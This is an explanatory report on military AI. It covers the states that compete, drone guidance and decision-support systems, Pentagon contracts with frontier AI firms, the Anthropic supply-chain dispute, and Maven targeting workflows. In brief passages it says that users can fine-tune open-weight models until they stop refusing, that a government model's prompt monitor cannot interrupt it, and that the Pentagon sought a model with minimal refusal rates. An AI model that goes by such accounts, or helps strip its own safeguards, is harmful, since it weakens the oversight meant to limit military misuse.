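# Which states compete in military AI, and how governments work with AI firms

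## What military AI is and who makes it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from paperwork and intelligence analysis to guiding weapons. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War) has more than 300 such projects in development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article covers an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress. Arms manufacturers and small start-ups write some of this software. Other parts depend on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which companies built for civilian customers. Frontier AI firms, the companies that train these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek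 in China.

Whether the United States and China are the only states competing in military AI depends on the kind of software, and so does how governments buy from, direct and regulate the companies that build the most capable models. This is because different kinds of software have different requirements and come from different makers.

### Three kinds of system

The most familiar kind is the general model, a large language model trained on vast amounts of text that answers requests in ordinary language and can draft, summarise, translate and write code. The Pentagon offers its staff several of these models through GenAI.mil, an internal web portal. Google's Gemini came first, and versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Filling in travel forms is a typical task. The portal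 had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

General models are also used for intelligence work. In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic said the national security uses of its model, Claude, include intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

A decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes targets, plans or priorities to a human who decides. Such systems can be simple. Russian forces in Ukraine use one program, Glaz, to extract exact coordinates from drone video and another, Groza, to calculate range and firing data, according to Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student research report from the University of Pennsylvania. Together they shorten the time between spotting a vehicle and having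 the data needed to fire at it, and a commander decides whether to fire. The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to American commanders, is a much larger system of the same general type.

Perception and navigation software runs on the drone or other weapon itself, where it recognises objects in the camera image and steers. A pilot flies a small first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching its video, and usually loses the drone when jamming cuts the radio link. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module named TFL-1 that uses such software to complete the flight. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) describes how the pilot finds and marks the target, the camera locks on, and an on-board computer flies the last 500 metres.

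A drone of this sort is not an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. DroneXL (2026) makes the same point about another drone that uses the company's guidance, since a human still decides to strike and the machine controls only the final approach. But the company has published plans to move toward autonomous search and attack.

Some military products use general-purpose AI models. Palantir's software for commanders has run on models from several companies, and Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, presented a combat vehicle in early 2025 that uses a DeepSeek model, as Grantland and colleagues note. It is therefore hard to tell from a model's name how a military uses it, since people may use the same product to fill in a form in one office and to help rank targets in another.

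### What each kind needs

Training a frontier model takes data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, internet-scale text and code, and researchers whom every large technology company wants to hire. Civilian customers and investors pay for most of this. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between the two. Anthropic says that it gave up several hundred million dollars of revenue when it cut off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. If that figure is right, those customers alone were worth more to the company than the whole military contract.

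An armed force that wanted its own frontier model would have to pay the full cost of developing it, and pay again for each new generation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the industry's leader can change every month or even every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Buying models is cheaper and keeps the buyer closer to the state of the art.

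After the purchase, the armed force must still supply a secure network, trained staff, and its own data in a form that software can read. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a private subscription to Claude produced as much as four hours on government systems. At work, the official could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the network and its rules are the bottleneck, since the models on GenAI.mil are among the best available.

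Decision-support systems depend even more on the military's own data. The US Defense Logistics Agency waits two to five years for some weapon parts, and it wants software that predicts shortages early enough to order parts in time. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the agency's chief information officer told a conference that the agency must first replace inconsistent records in various systems with a single authoritative source.

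Combining data also creates new secrets. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom. In Lee's example, a system uses maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans to infer which units are likely to be unready within 60 days. No single document contains that assessment, and an enemy would value it more than any of the inputs. This is one reason such software ends up on classified networks, where civilian engineers need a security clearance to work on it.

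Testing has to continue after delivery, because a system that performs well on old data may fail on new terrain or against a new enemy tactic. The American record on this is patchy. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten Pentagon projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, KJZZ reports. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so the figures suggest a weakness but do not show how large it is.

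Software on board a drone needs far fewer resources. It has one narrow task and can run on a cheap computer. The Fourth Law works on object recognition for very low-cost hardware and raised its money from venture funds and private investors, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Its module for drones that intercept Shahed attack drones costs $300, or about $800 with a camera, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones*. A complete strike drone with TFL-1 was to sell for 18,500 hryvnias, a few hundred dollars, when series production began in September 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025).

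A small company cannot recreate real jamming, smoke and weather in a workshop, so it needs soldiers to test its product. Ukrainian brigades tried TFL-1 at the front for several months before the drone maker Vyriy adopted it, according to Defence Matters. The developers claim two to four times as many successful hits for about a tenth more cost, but they have published no independent test data, so the military benefit is much less well established than the low price.

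### One request on a classified network

A classified network is a set of computers that an armed force keeps separate from the public internet to handle secrets. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". GenAI.mil works at Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 is for secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for Levels 6 and 7. The companies include the chip maker Nvidia, the cloud providers Microsoft and Amazon, and the model developers OpenAI and Google (DefenseScoop, 2026).

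Suppose that an intelligence analyst wants to know which bridges in a region could still carry tanks. In simplified form, the request travels like this:

1. The analyst types the question into the integrator's software. An integrator is a company, such as Palantir, that joins data, maps and models from many sources in one application. The armed force decides who has an account and which data each person may see.
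2. The software collects the relevant reports and images, adds standing instructions for the model (a system prompt) and sends the bundle on. The integrator can shape the answer at this point. White House purchasing rules, which The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) summarises, mention system prompts, filters and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) among the controls that a vendor may add to another company's model.
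3. The bundle reaches a secure server that holds a copy of the model. The cloud provider keeps the machines running. The chip maker sold the processors and has no part in the exchange; its influence, and that of governments that restrict chip exports, lies in who could buy the processors in the first place.
4. The model computes an answer. Its developer shaped the model's behaviour in training but does not see the question.
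5. The answer passes back through the integrator's filters to the screen. The analyst checks it against the original reports, and a commander decides what to do with it.

The developer's absence from the fourth step matters a great deal because developers set usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with their models. Anthropic's policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted an all-lawful-purposes clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. When the talks failed, it excluded the company as a supply-chain risk. Two courts then had to determine what a developer can do to a model on a military network.

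The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found on 27 August 2026 that Anthropic's usage policy was a purely contractual limit. Once Anthropic supplies the model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the deployed copy or shut it off. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot interrupt the model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new version before it goes into service. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had told another court in April that it had no "kill switch". The government later abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

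The developer has far more influence before delivery, since training can make a model refuse certain tasks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met such refusals in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic then worked with the government to remove the obstacle. A federal appeals court in Washington gave this kind of influence great weight when it ruled two to one on 25 September that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). That ruling may not be final. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government was still urging the full court to refuse a rehearing. The two decisions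 rest on different statutes and reach opposite results. Their technical accounts are much the same, but they differ over how much a buyer should fear the choices a developer makes before delivery.

An armed force can protect itself by keeping its AI models replaceable. Vincent reports Michael as saying that by 10 September all the work in Palantir's Maven software had moved from Claude to other models, as had about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work overall. Commanders kept the same application while the model beneath it changed. But the replacement was slow, with about a tenth of the classified work still to move six months after the Pentagon ordered the change.

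### Models on the developer's servers and open-weight models

Most civilian customers instead reach a frontier model over the internet, through servers run by its developer. The developer can therefore inspect or block requests, close an account, or replace the model overnight. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. If an armed force used a model this way, the developer could see the force's questions and enforce its own usage policy.

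At the opposite extreme, the developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine the model's answers, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The licence may set conditions, but the developer has no connection through which to notice a breach and often doesn't know who the users are. Users can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing requests. DeepSeek releases models in this form, so an arms maker can build one into a vehicle without signing a contract with the company or telling it. But the user has to find the chips, engineers and security testers, and has no developer support when the model fails.

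When an armed force runs a closed model on a classified network, the developer cannot monitor its use, just as with an open-weight model. But the developer still owns the weights, the armed force needs a contract to hold them, and the developer can decline to supply the next version. A government that uses open weights does not have to negotiate for upgrades, but it depends on some developer continuing to publish models good enough to be worth using.

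## How to count the states that compete

The number of states that compete in military AI depends on what one counts. The United States and China lead by a wide margin in frontier models and in compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run these models. A count based on use in combat would include Israel, Ukraine and Russia but not China. If any publicly documented activity counts, more than 70 states qualify. Most of these criteria measure only indirectly what an armed force can do.

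### Models and computing power

One simple measure is the number of leading models that each country's developers release. American developers released 50 in 2025, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers five, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of an annual report from Stanford University. A list that long must include some models below the frontier, and it gives a small model the same weight as a very large one. Dror Poleg instead weighted models by the estimated computing power used to train them. On that measure, with data up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

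American and Chinese models are much closer in quality than in number. In March 2026 the best American model was 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals, according to BestHub. Both measures are based on where a company trained a model, which is a poor guide to who can use it. An arms maker in any country can download DeepSeek's weights, and the guidance software on a Ukrainian drone does not need a frontier model.

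Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write in *The AI Divide* that the United States and China command 90% of global computing power and employ 70% of the world's top machine learning researchers. The computing figure is widely quoted, but the article gives no source for either number.

The 90% agrees with older data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. In May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large chip clusters, and China 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same two figures as shares of the systems in its dataset. A newer estimate is lower, at about 82%. An October 2026 analysis of customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10%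 in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18% is more than China's share, but it is spread over many states, and foreign companies may own much of it.

China's share is the least certain part of these estimates. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of compute) into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its totals. China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 11% when it measures Epoch's ownership data in gigawatts of electrical power,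 but measuring power instead of computing capacity raises China's share because its chips do less work per watt.

Hosting chips, owning them and using them are also different things. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that relays Epoch's data, describes the United States as controlling about 75% of frontier compute, but the original figure measures where the clusters are located. Companies own most of this hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most frontier developers, however, train on chips they do not own, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. A government benefits from this capacity in a war only if it can buy or commandeer it.

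Careless counts can make a state look like a competitor when it is not. Voronoi (2025) ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world in computing power, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from around 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to equal more than 120 H100s. Its total for the United States, 39.6 million, is more than twice the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The ranking probably includes data centres that developers have announced but not built.

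No state controls the whole supply chain for AI chips. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and it needs machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore have influence over the competition that their own stocks of compute do not reflect.

The 70% figure for researchers is harder to check. TIME cites an analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that China produces far more top researchers than the United States and that many of them work in America. But the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. Such figures go out of date quickly, and they can count researchers toward one country when another educated them and may win them back.

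### Money

The two leading states attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other states together, according to Winter-Levy and Leicht. Bego (2026) reports in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, that investors put about three times as much into American defence technology as into that of all the European NATO countries. The American lead is larger in compute, where the United States has more than fifteen times as much as the European Union, according to MUFG's figures. Europe is thus a much more serious competitor in military start-ups than in frontier models.

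Growth rates make Europe look stronger than it is. Venture investment in the EU's dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, rose by around 80% between 2024 and 2025, but from a low base, and large late-stage deals remain rare. Bego also puts private defence investment in 2025 at more than $48 billion, but that figure comes from a PitchBook report from August 2025, before the year ended, so it is rough at best. Private investment figures also exclude government spending, which distorts any comparison with a state that funds its arms industry directly.

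Public spending on defence AI would be a better guide if governments reported it in the same way. Grantland and colleagues report that France plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. The Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, according to Bego, but that sum does not separate AI from everything else those companies sell. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes South Korea's $75 billion commitment to sovereign AI, meaning models, data and compute that a state controls without depending on another state's firms. Only part of that national programme could count as military. These sums cover different years and different goods, so they cannot be used to rank the United States, China and France.

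### In service, in combat and for sale

A count of systems in service would come closest to what most people mean by military AI, but the available figures mostly cover other things. The Pentagon's 300 or more projects are in development. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), reports that Ukraine has more than 200 companies involved in making AI-powered drones, but some of them may have delivered very little. Chinese engineers have experimented with drone swarms and with ground robots they call "robot wolves". Grantland and colleagues quote the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, as saying that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence how mature such systems are, or whether China has fielded weapons with greater autonomy.

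Use in combat is easier to establish, and China does not meet this test. Its new systems have never been used in war, according to Grantland and colleagues. The United States has used AI in war on a large scale. Palantir's Maven, running Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026, Späth reports. In Gaza, Israeli software made it possible to produce around 100 targets a day, compared with 50 per year previously. Ukraine and Russia both use AI in drone operations. Gupta adds India, which used AI-assisted targeting in its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025.

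This measure favours states that happen to have been at war. China's absence may reflect decades without a major war more than a lack of technology. The target counts also measure speed, so software that quickly proposed the wrong buildings would score well. "AI in combat" can also mean something modest. Bego notes that on the drones in Ukraine, it mainly helps pilots lock on to targets and cope with jamming.

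Exports show what foreign armed forces are willing to pay for. The United States and China have both used their technology industries to extend their influence, and some smaller states do the same on a lesser scale. Bego describes South Korea as an important supplier of military equipment to Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Turkey and Ukraine, which are strong in battlefield use but weak in frontier AI, build partnerships through drones that increasingly have some autonomy. But total drone sales don't distinguish drones with guidance software from those without it. They also attribute a drone's full value to the seller, although it may depend on imported chips.

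### What the Global Military AI Tracker counts

Published strategies are the easiest thing to count, and lists that include them tend to be long. The *Global Military AI Tracker*, a website, covers 73 countries besides the United States and China. According to its update of 9 June 2026, all 73 had documented military AI activity and 54 had a strategy or policy. The site lists no author or institution, so readers cannot tell who made these judgements or what expertise they had.

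The score of 73 out of 73 does not prove that every country has joined the competition, because it comes partly from how the compilers chose the countries. They included countries in or near the top 50 by military spending or troop numbers, every country that academic literature calls a middle power (a state with real military and economic weight that does not control the full set of chips, cloud and models), and any other country with documented defence-AI activity. Countries included for that last reason have such activity by definition.

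The tracker still supports the modest claim that every large military and middle power on its list has some publicly documented military AI activity. Its map has a category for listed countries with no documented activity, and that category is empty.

The tracker may count a state for very little military AI activity. A partnership with the developer of a general model counts if the technology is "credibly positioned for use" by an armed force, an intelligence service or even a defence contractor. Purchases from foreign suppliers also count, including those of "enabling platforms and infrastructure". A general national AI strategy can count as a military policy if it has security implications. A state that has only bought equipment abroad can therefore appear in the same total as Israel. To count the states that make military AI, it is better to use the tracker's separate column for domestic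 programmes and leave out entries that rest on drones alone, which the compilers themselves treat with caution.

Other trackers give different totals. According to MacKenzie, in *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) compares military AI policies in 45 countries, and much of what it found is guidance or political signalling without binding force. *ArmsWatch* covers five countries: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Israel and Ukraine. It says the list is short because the work is unfinished. If every country covered counted as a competitor, the total would be 45 using ARI's map, five using *ArmsWatch*, and 75 using the first tracker with the two leaders added to its list.

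### One race, two or three

Winter-Levy and Leicht start from the claim that the United States and China will control the future of AI. The figures for compute and frontier models support the view that these two lead everyone else. But the October 2026 estimate gives the United States about seven times China's compute, so the figures do not show two equal rivals. Describing the competition as a two-state race also leaves out most of the states that have used AI in war. *The AI Divide* is mainly about AI as an economic and strategic resource, and its headline figures do not show which states have effective weapons.

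Bego separates three parallel races: for the frontier, for diffusion (spreading AI through an economy) and for application (finding uses for it). China and smaller states are better placed in the second and third. Israel, for example, ranks 29th in the world by GDP and 97th by population, but seventh on one 2024 index of national AI industries. A state can lead in one race and trail in another, as the figures for Ukraine and South Korea also suggest.

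The evidence for a shift in the overall balance is weaker. The United States and China still account for the largest share of investment in defence technology. Bego calls the paper's conclusions speculative and does not assess AI's value on the battlefield, so success in the race for application could mean a larger market share without any military advantage.

Späth describes two contests. The United States and China are in a first-past-the-post race for the best models, the most compute and the best researchers. Other states need only AI that is good enough, which they can get without building frontier models because open models repeatedly close most of the gap to the frontier within months, a mechanism Späth calls a "rubber band". The institute produced the paper in cooperation with the Austrian Ministry of Defence. Austria belongs to the second group, which may explain the interest in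 what such states can still do.

The compute figures fit this division well, but its two halves are in tension. In a first-past-the-post race the winner takes everything, while the rubber band implies that a lead lasts only months. Both can hold only if the first state to reach some level gains an advantage that later imitation cannot undo, and a 2.7% lead in March 2026 is no evidence of that. Späth also says that the catching up may not last, because frontier firms are trying to stop others from copying their models. The second group is very mixed, since it includes Israel and Ukraine, which develop their own systems and use them in war, as well as states that buy nearly everything. Bego's division is more useful for military purposes, provided that "application" means systems that soldiers use.

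### Whether diffusion matters more than invention

These framings rest on an argument that Bego takes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and great-power competition. In a January 2026 interview with the *South China Morning Post*, Ding argued that the secret to winning the AI race is diffusion, not innovation. The reasoning applies to any technology with many uses. An invention adds little to a country's strength while only a few laboratories have it, and much more once thousands of firms, offices and military units have trained people to use it and changed how they work. A country that did not invent the technology can be better at making these changes than the one that did.

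Itai Barsade and Michael Horowitz made a similar case about defence in *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). They expected middle powers to gain from narrow tools, such as obstacle detection for delivery drones, which an army could adapt for surveillance. Such tools could help these countries meet their existing security goals but would not make them military superpowers. They also warned that adapting civilian tools for military use is never seamless, since software trained to drive on American roads may fail on a battlefield with broken roads and explosives.

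Evidence from the Pentagon gives some support to Ding's view. If one official's complaint about GenAI.mil is typical, the network and its rules limit staff more than the models do. In that case, a rival with weaker models but better access to them could get more out of AI in similar offices. But the American campaign against Iran shows that a country that leads in frontier AI can also put its models to use quickly.

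Winter-Levy and Leicht give the most direct reply. They accept that countries behind the frontier in earlier technological revolutions could adopt new capabilities gradually and catch up, but they expect AI to be different for two reasons. First, more compute lets a company train better models, which attract more users and revenue, which pay for more compute. Second, a state cannot stockpile AI like weapons or fuel, because each query goes to servers run by a foreign company, and a foreign government can order that company to cut off access.

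The point about access is strong for a hospital or a bank that uses a model over the internet. It is weaker for an armed force that has a copy of a model on its own classified machines, or that uses open weights, which nobody can withdraw. Winter-Levy and Leicht anticipate this objection and answer that any such copy soon falls behind without updates. They also concede that a cut-off would do limited damage now, because few essential services, including military systems, depend on frontier AI. They worry about the damage it could do once more services depend on it.

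The disagreement therefore depends on how much better a frontier model is than the next best one at a given military task. Winter-Levy and Leicht themselves say the success of any middle power's strategy depends above all on this. Cheap, narrow software already steers drones through jamming well enough to sell. Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that defence against cyberattacks is different because it increasingly requires close relations with AI developers and reliable compute. They also raise the possibility that models behind the frontier will be good enough for attack but not for defence, particularly in cyber operations and biological weapons. A state far from the frontier could then seriously threaten others without being able to protect itself.

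## How the United States puts commercial models on military networks

The United States is home to most of the leading frontier AI firms, but its armed forces cannot start using a new model as soon as it comes out. The Pentagon and the company first sign an agreement, often for a prototype. Security officials then have to approve the software for a particular network, and engineers have to connect it to military data before staff can use it. For several years, some of the companies were also unwilling to do military work.

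### Project Maven and the firms' change of policy

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Its drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than its analysts could watch, and some footage went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Software that recognised vehicles and people could show analysts where to look. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over soon afterwards and has been the main industrial partner since.

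The name "Maven" now covers both this programme, which still produces image-recognition software, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's map-based application for commanders. The application uses that software along with many other inputs. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East supplied it with data from 179 sources.

Other AI developers also had rules against military work, and they dropped or loosened them over about a year. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025, Google gave up its ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that much of the military's work with generative AI (software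 that produces text, images or code) still consisted of small projects and tests that month. OpenAI and Meta therefore changed their rules before the military was a large customer for such models, perhaps because they expected it to become one.

### The July 2025 agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, though a company could receive much less.

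The agreements were for prototypes. The Pentagon usually buys prototypes through "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that these agreements and online marketplaces had cut the time to choose a supplier from months to less than ten days, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). On one such marketplace, a company can meet the competition requirement with a five-minute video.

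The four companies' commitments became public in September 2026. The Intercept had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of which the government had heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", wording that could cover almost anything from logistics to combat.

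The agreements also cover more than software. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, comment on its AI strategy, and brief it on how well their models perform and what they expect future ones to do. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises that simulate real situations. Google also agreed to run seminars on responsible AI and to brief officials on how adversaries use the technology. In return, the Pentagon may share test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Developers can use such information to decide what to build next, so the agreements could influence the companies' products as well as the military's plans.

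The companies' promise to provide "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers that their own future models may bring, has drawn particular criticism. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. In her view, the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have emphasised risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. The companies know things about their unreleased models that outsiders cannot, but the Pentagon needs some way to check what they tell it. Its AI office did not fully answer when DefenseScoop asked whether and how the Pentagon had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the contracts.

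Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, argues that the documents cast doubt on the limits the companies claim to have set. She points out that the companies speak of "red lines" on autonomous weapons after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". The contracts do list autonomous systems among the areas in which the companies will refine their models. But that term is much broader than autonomous weapons and would include a driverless supply truck, so the published passages do not show that any company agreed to build autonomous weapons.

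The Pentagon expanded the agreements after 2025, adding deliverables whose descriptions the government redacted. An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February 2026 lets the company place its own engineers with the armed forces, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in each region. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have laxer terms, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

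Another clause is in dispute. The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's contract that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines a request (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. Both OpenAI and the Pentagon say the final contract does not contain the clause. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for such a model, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed. The Intercept discloses that it has a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI.

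### Approval for classified networks

Before software can run on a military network, officials must grant it an "authority to operate", a formal decision that its security risks are acceptable. Stanley described this step and the interim permission needed for testing as a bottleneck that is very hard to get around. His office is trying out AI tools to speed up approvals.

Anthropic was the first frontier AI firm to get its models onto classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude on those networks through its platform, and Claude was the language model in Maven until 2026. According to CSIS, Emil Michael has said that the Pentagon could not easily activate other models, because connecting one to a classified system takes far more work than putting it on a public cloud. Excluding Anthropic in March 2026 forced the Pentagon to do this work in a hurry.

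The main result was the May 2026 agreements for secret and top-secret networks. The War Department's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to Breaking Defense, the announcement first listed seven companies, and the Pentagon added Oracle later that day.

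The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies changed less than that number suggests. OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had announced in early March, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified networks for years, and it was not clear what the new agreements changed for them. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The Pentagon did not reply when DefenseScoop asked whether all eight already had permission to operate on the networks, according to *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

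The choice of Nvidia and Reflection marks a change of approach. Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, its family of open models, rather than on its chips. The Pentagon can inspect and modify open models itself, and Michael wants an American alternative to those that Chinese companies distribute worldwide.

All eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use", but an agreement can still include further conditions. A person familiar with one company's agreement told reporters that it requires human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and that it requires the military to respect constitutional rights. The person was not authorised to speak publicly, and the reporters did not name the company.

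By one account, the Pentagon has cut the time it takes to bring a new supplier onto its classified networks from 18 months or more to under three months. But Stanley said in September 2026 that going from a public call for proposals to authority to operate still "could be 18 months," and that his office was looking at every part of the schedule. The two figures may have different starting points. A company that has already signed an agreement and uses an approved cloud has less left to do than a newcomer. If so, the shorter time would apply to a company like Google but not to a small start-up with no government contracts.

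### Models inside Maven

CSIS describes how Maven works in the Pentagon's public demonstrations. An image-recognition model marks a possible target in live video with a yellow box. A user selects the target, and the software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it, with the time to strike, distance and fuel needed for each. The user then orders a strike and watches the result in the same application. Stanley said in March 2026 that people had previously done this across eight or nine systems and moved the information between them by hand.

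Palantir added large language models to a system that could already find and rank targets without them. Users can now ask questions in ordinary language, and the models can look for patterns in thousands of image detections over time or suggest courses of action. They can also help with clerical tasks, such as searching the rules on what intelligence the United States may share with allies, which is usually slow.

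How much the language models add is uncertain. One anonymous official inside the programme gave the journalist Katrina Manson an estimate that the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. According to Vincent, Michael said in September that soldiers who use Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But he was defending his own decision to replace Claude, and comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a product that the Pentagon was phasing out.

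Commanders use Maven for much more than targeting. Stanley said the war with Iran showed that the Pentagon needed a 90-day picture of its munitions to plan operations, and his office is adding supply, readiness and budget data to Maven. The more of these jobs commanders do in Maven, the harder Palantir is to replace, even if Maven's language models are easy to exchange.

### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff who use a frontier model do so through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 for unclassified work. ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT added to the portal in August 2026, is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to Vincent.

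The number of users has grown quickly, but officials count them in different ways. According to the May announcement, more than 1.3 million people had used the portal since it opened. On 12 June Michael said that 1.5 million of the Pentagon's 3.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Two weeks later, according to an official Department of War notice, just over 1.6 million people had ever used GenAI.mil. Michael was probably describing the total number of users, because it is hard to believe that more than nine in ten of the people who had ever tried the portal were using it daily.

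The latest figure is easier to interpret because it covers a fixed period. More than two million people used the portal in a single week, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 24 September 2026). That would be more than half of the workforce, a few weeks after ChatGPT and Grok arrived.

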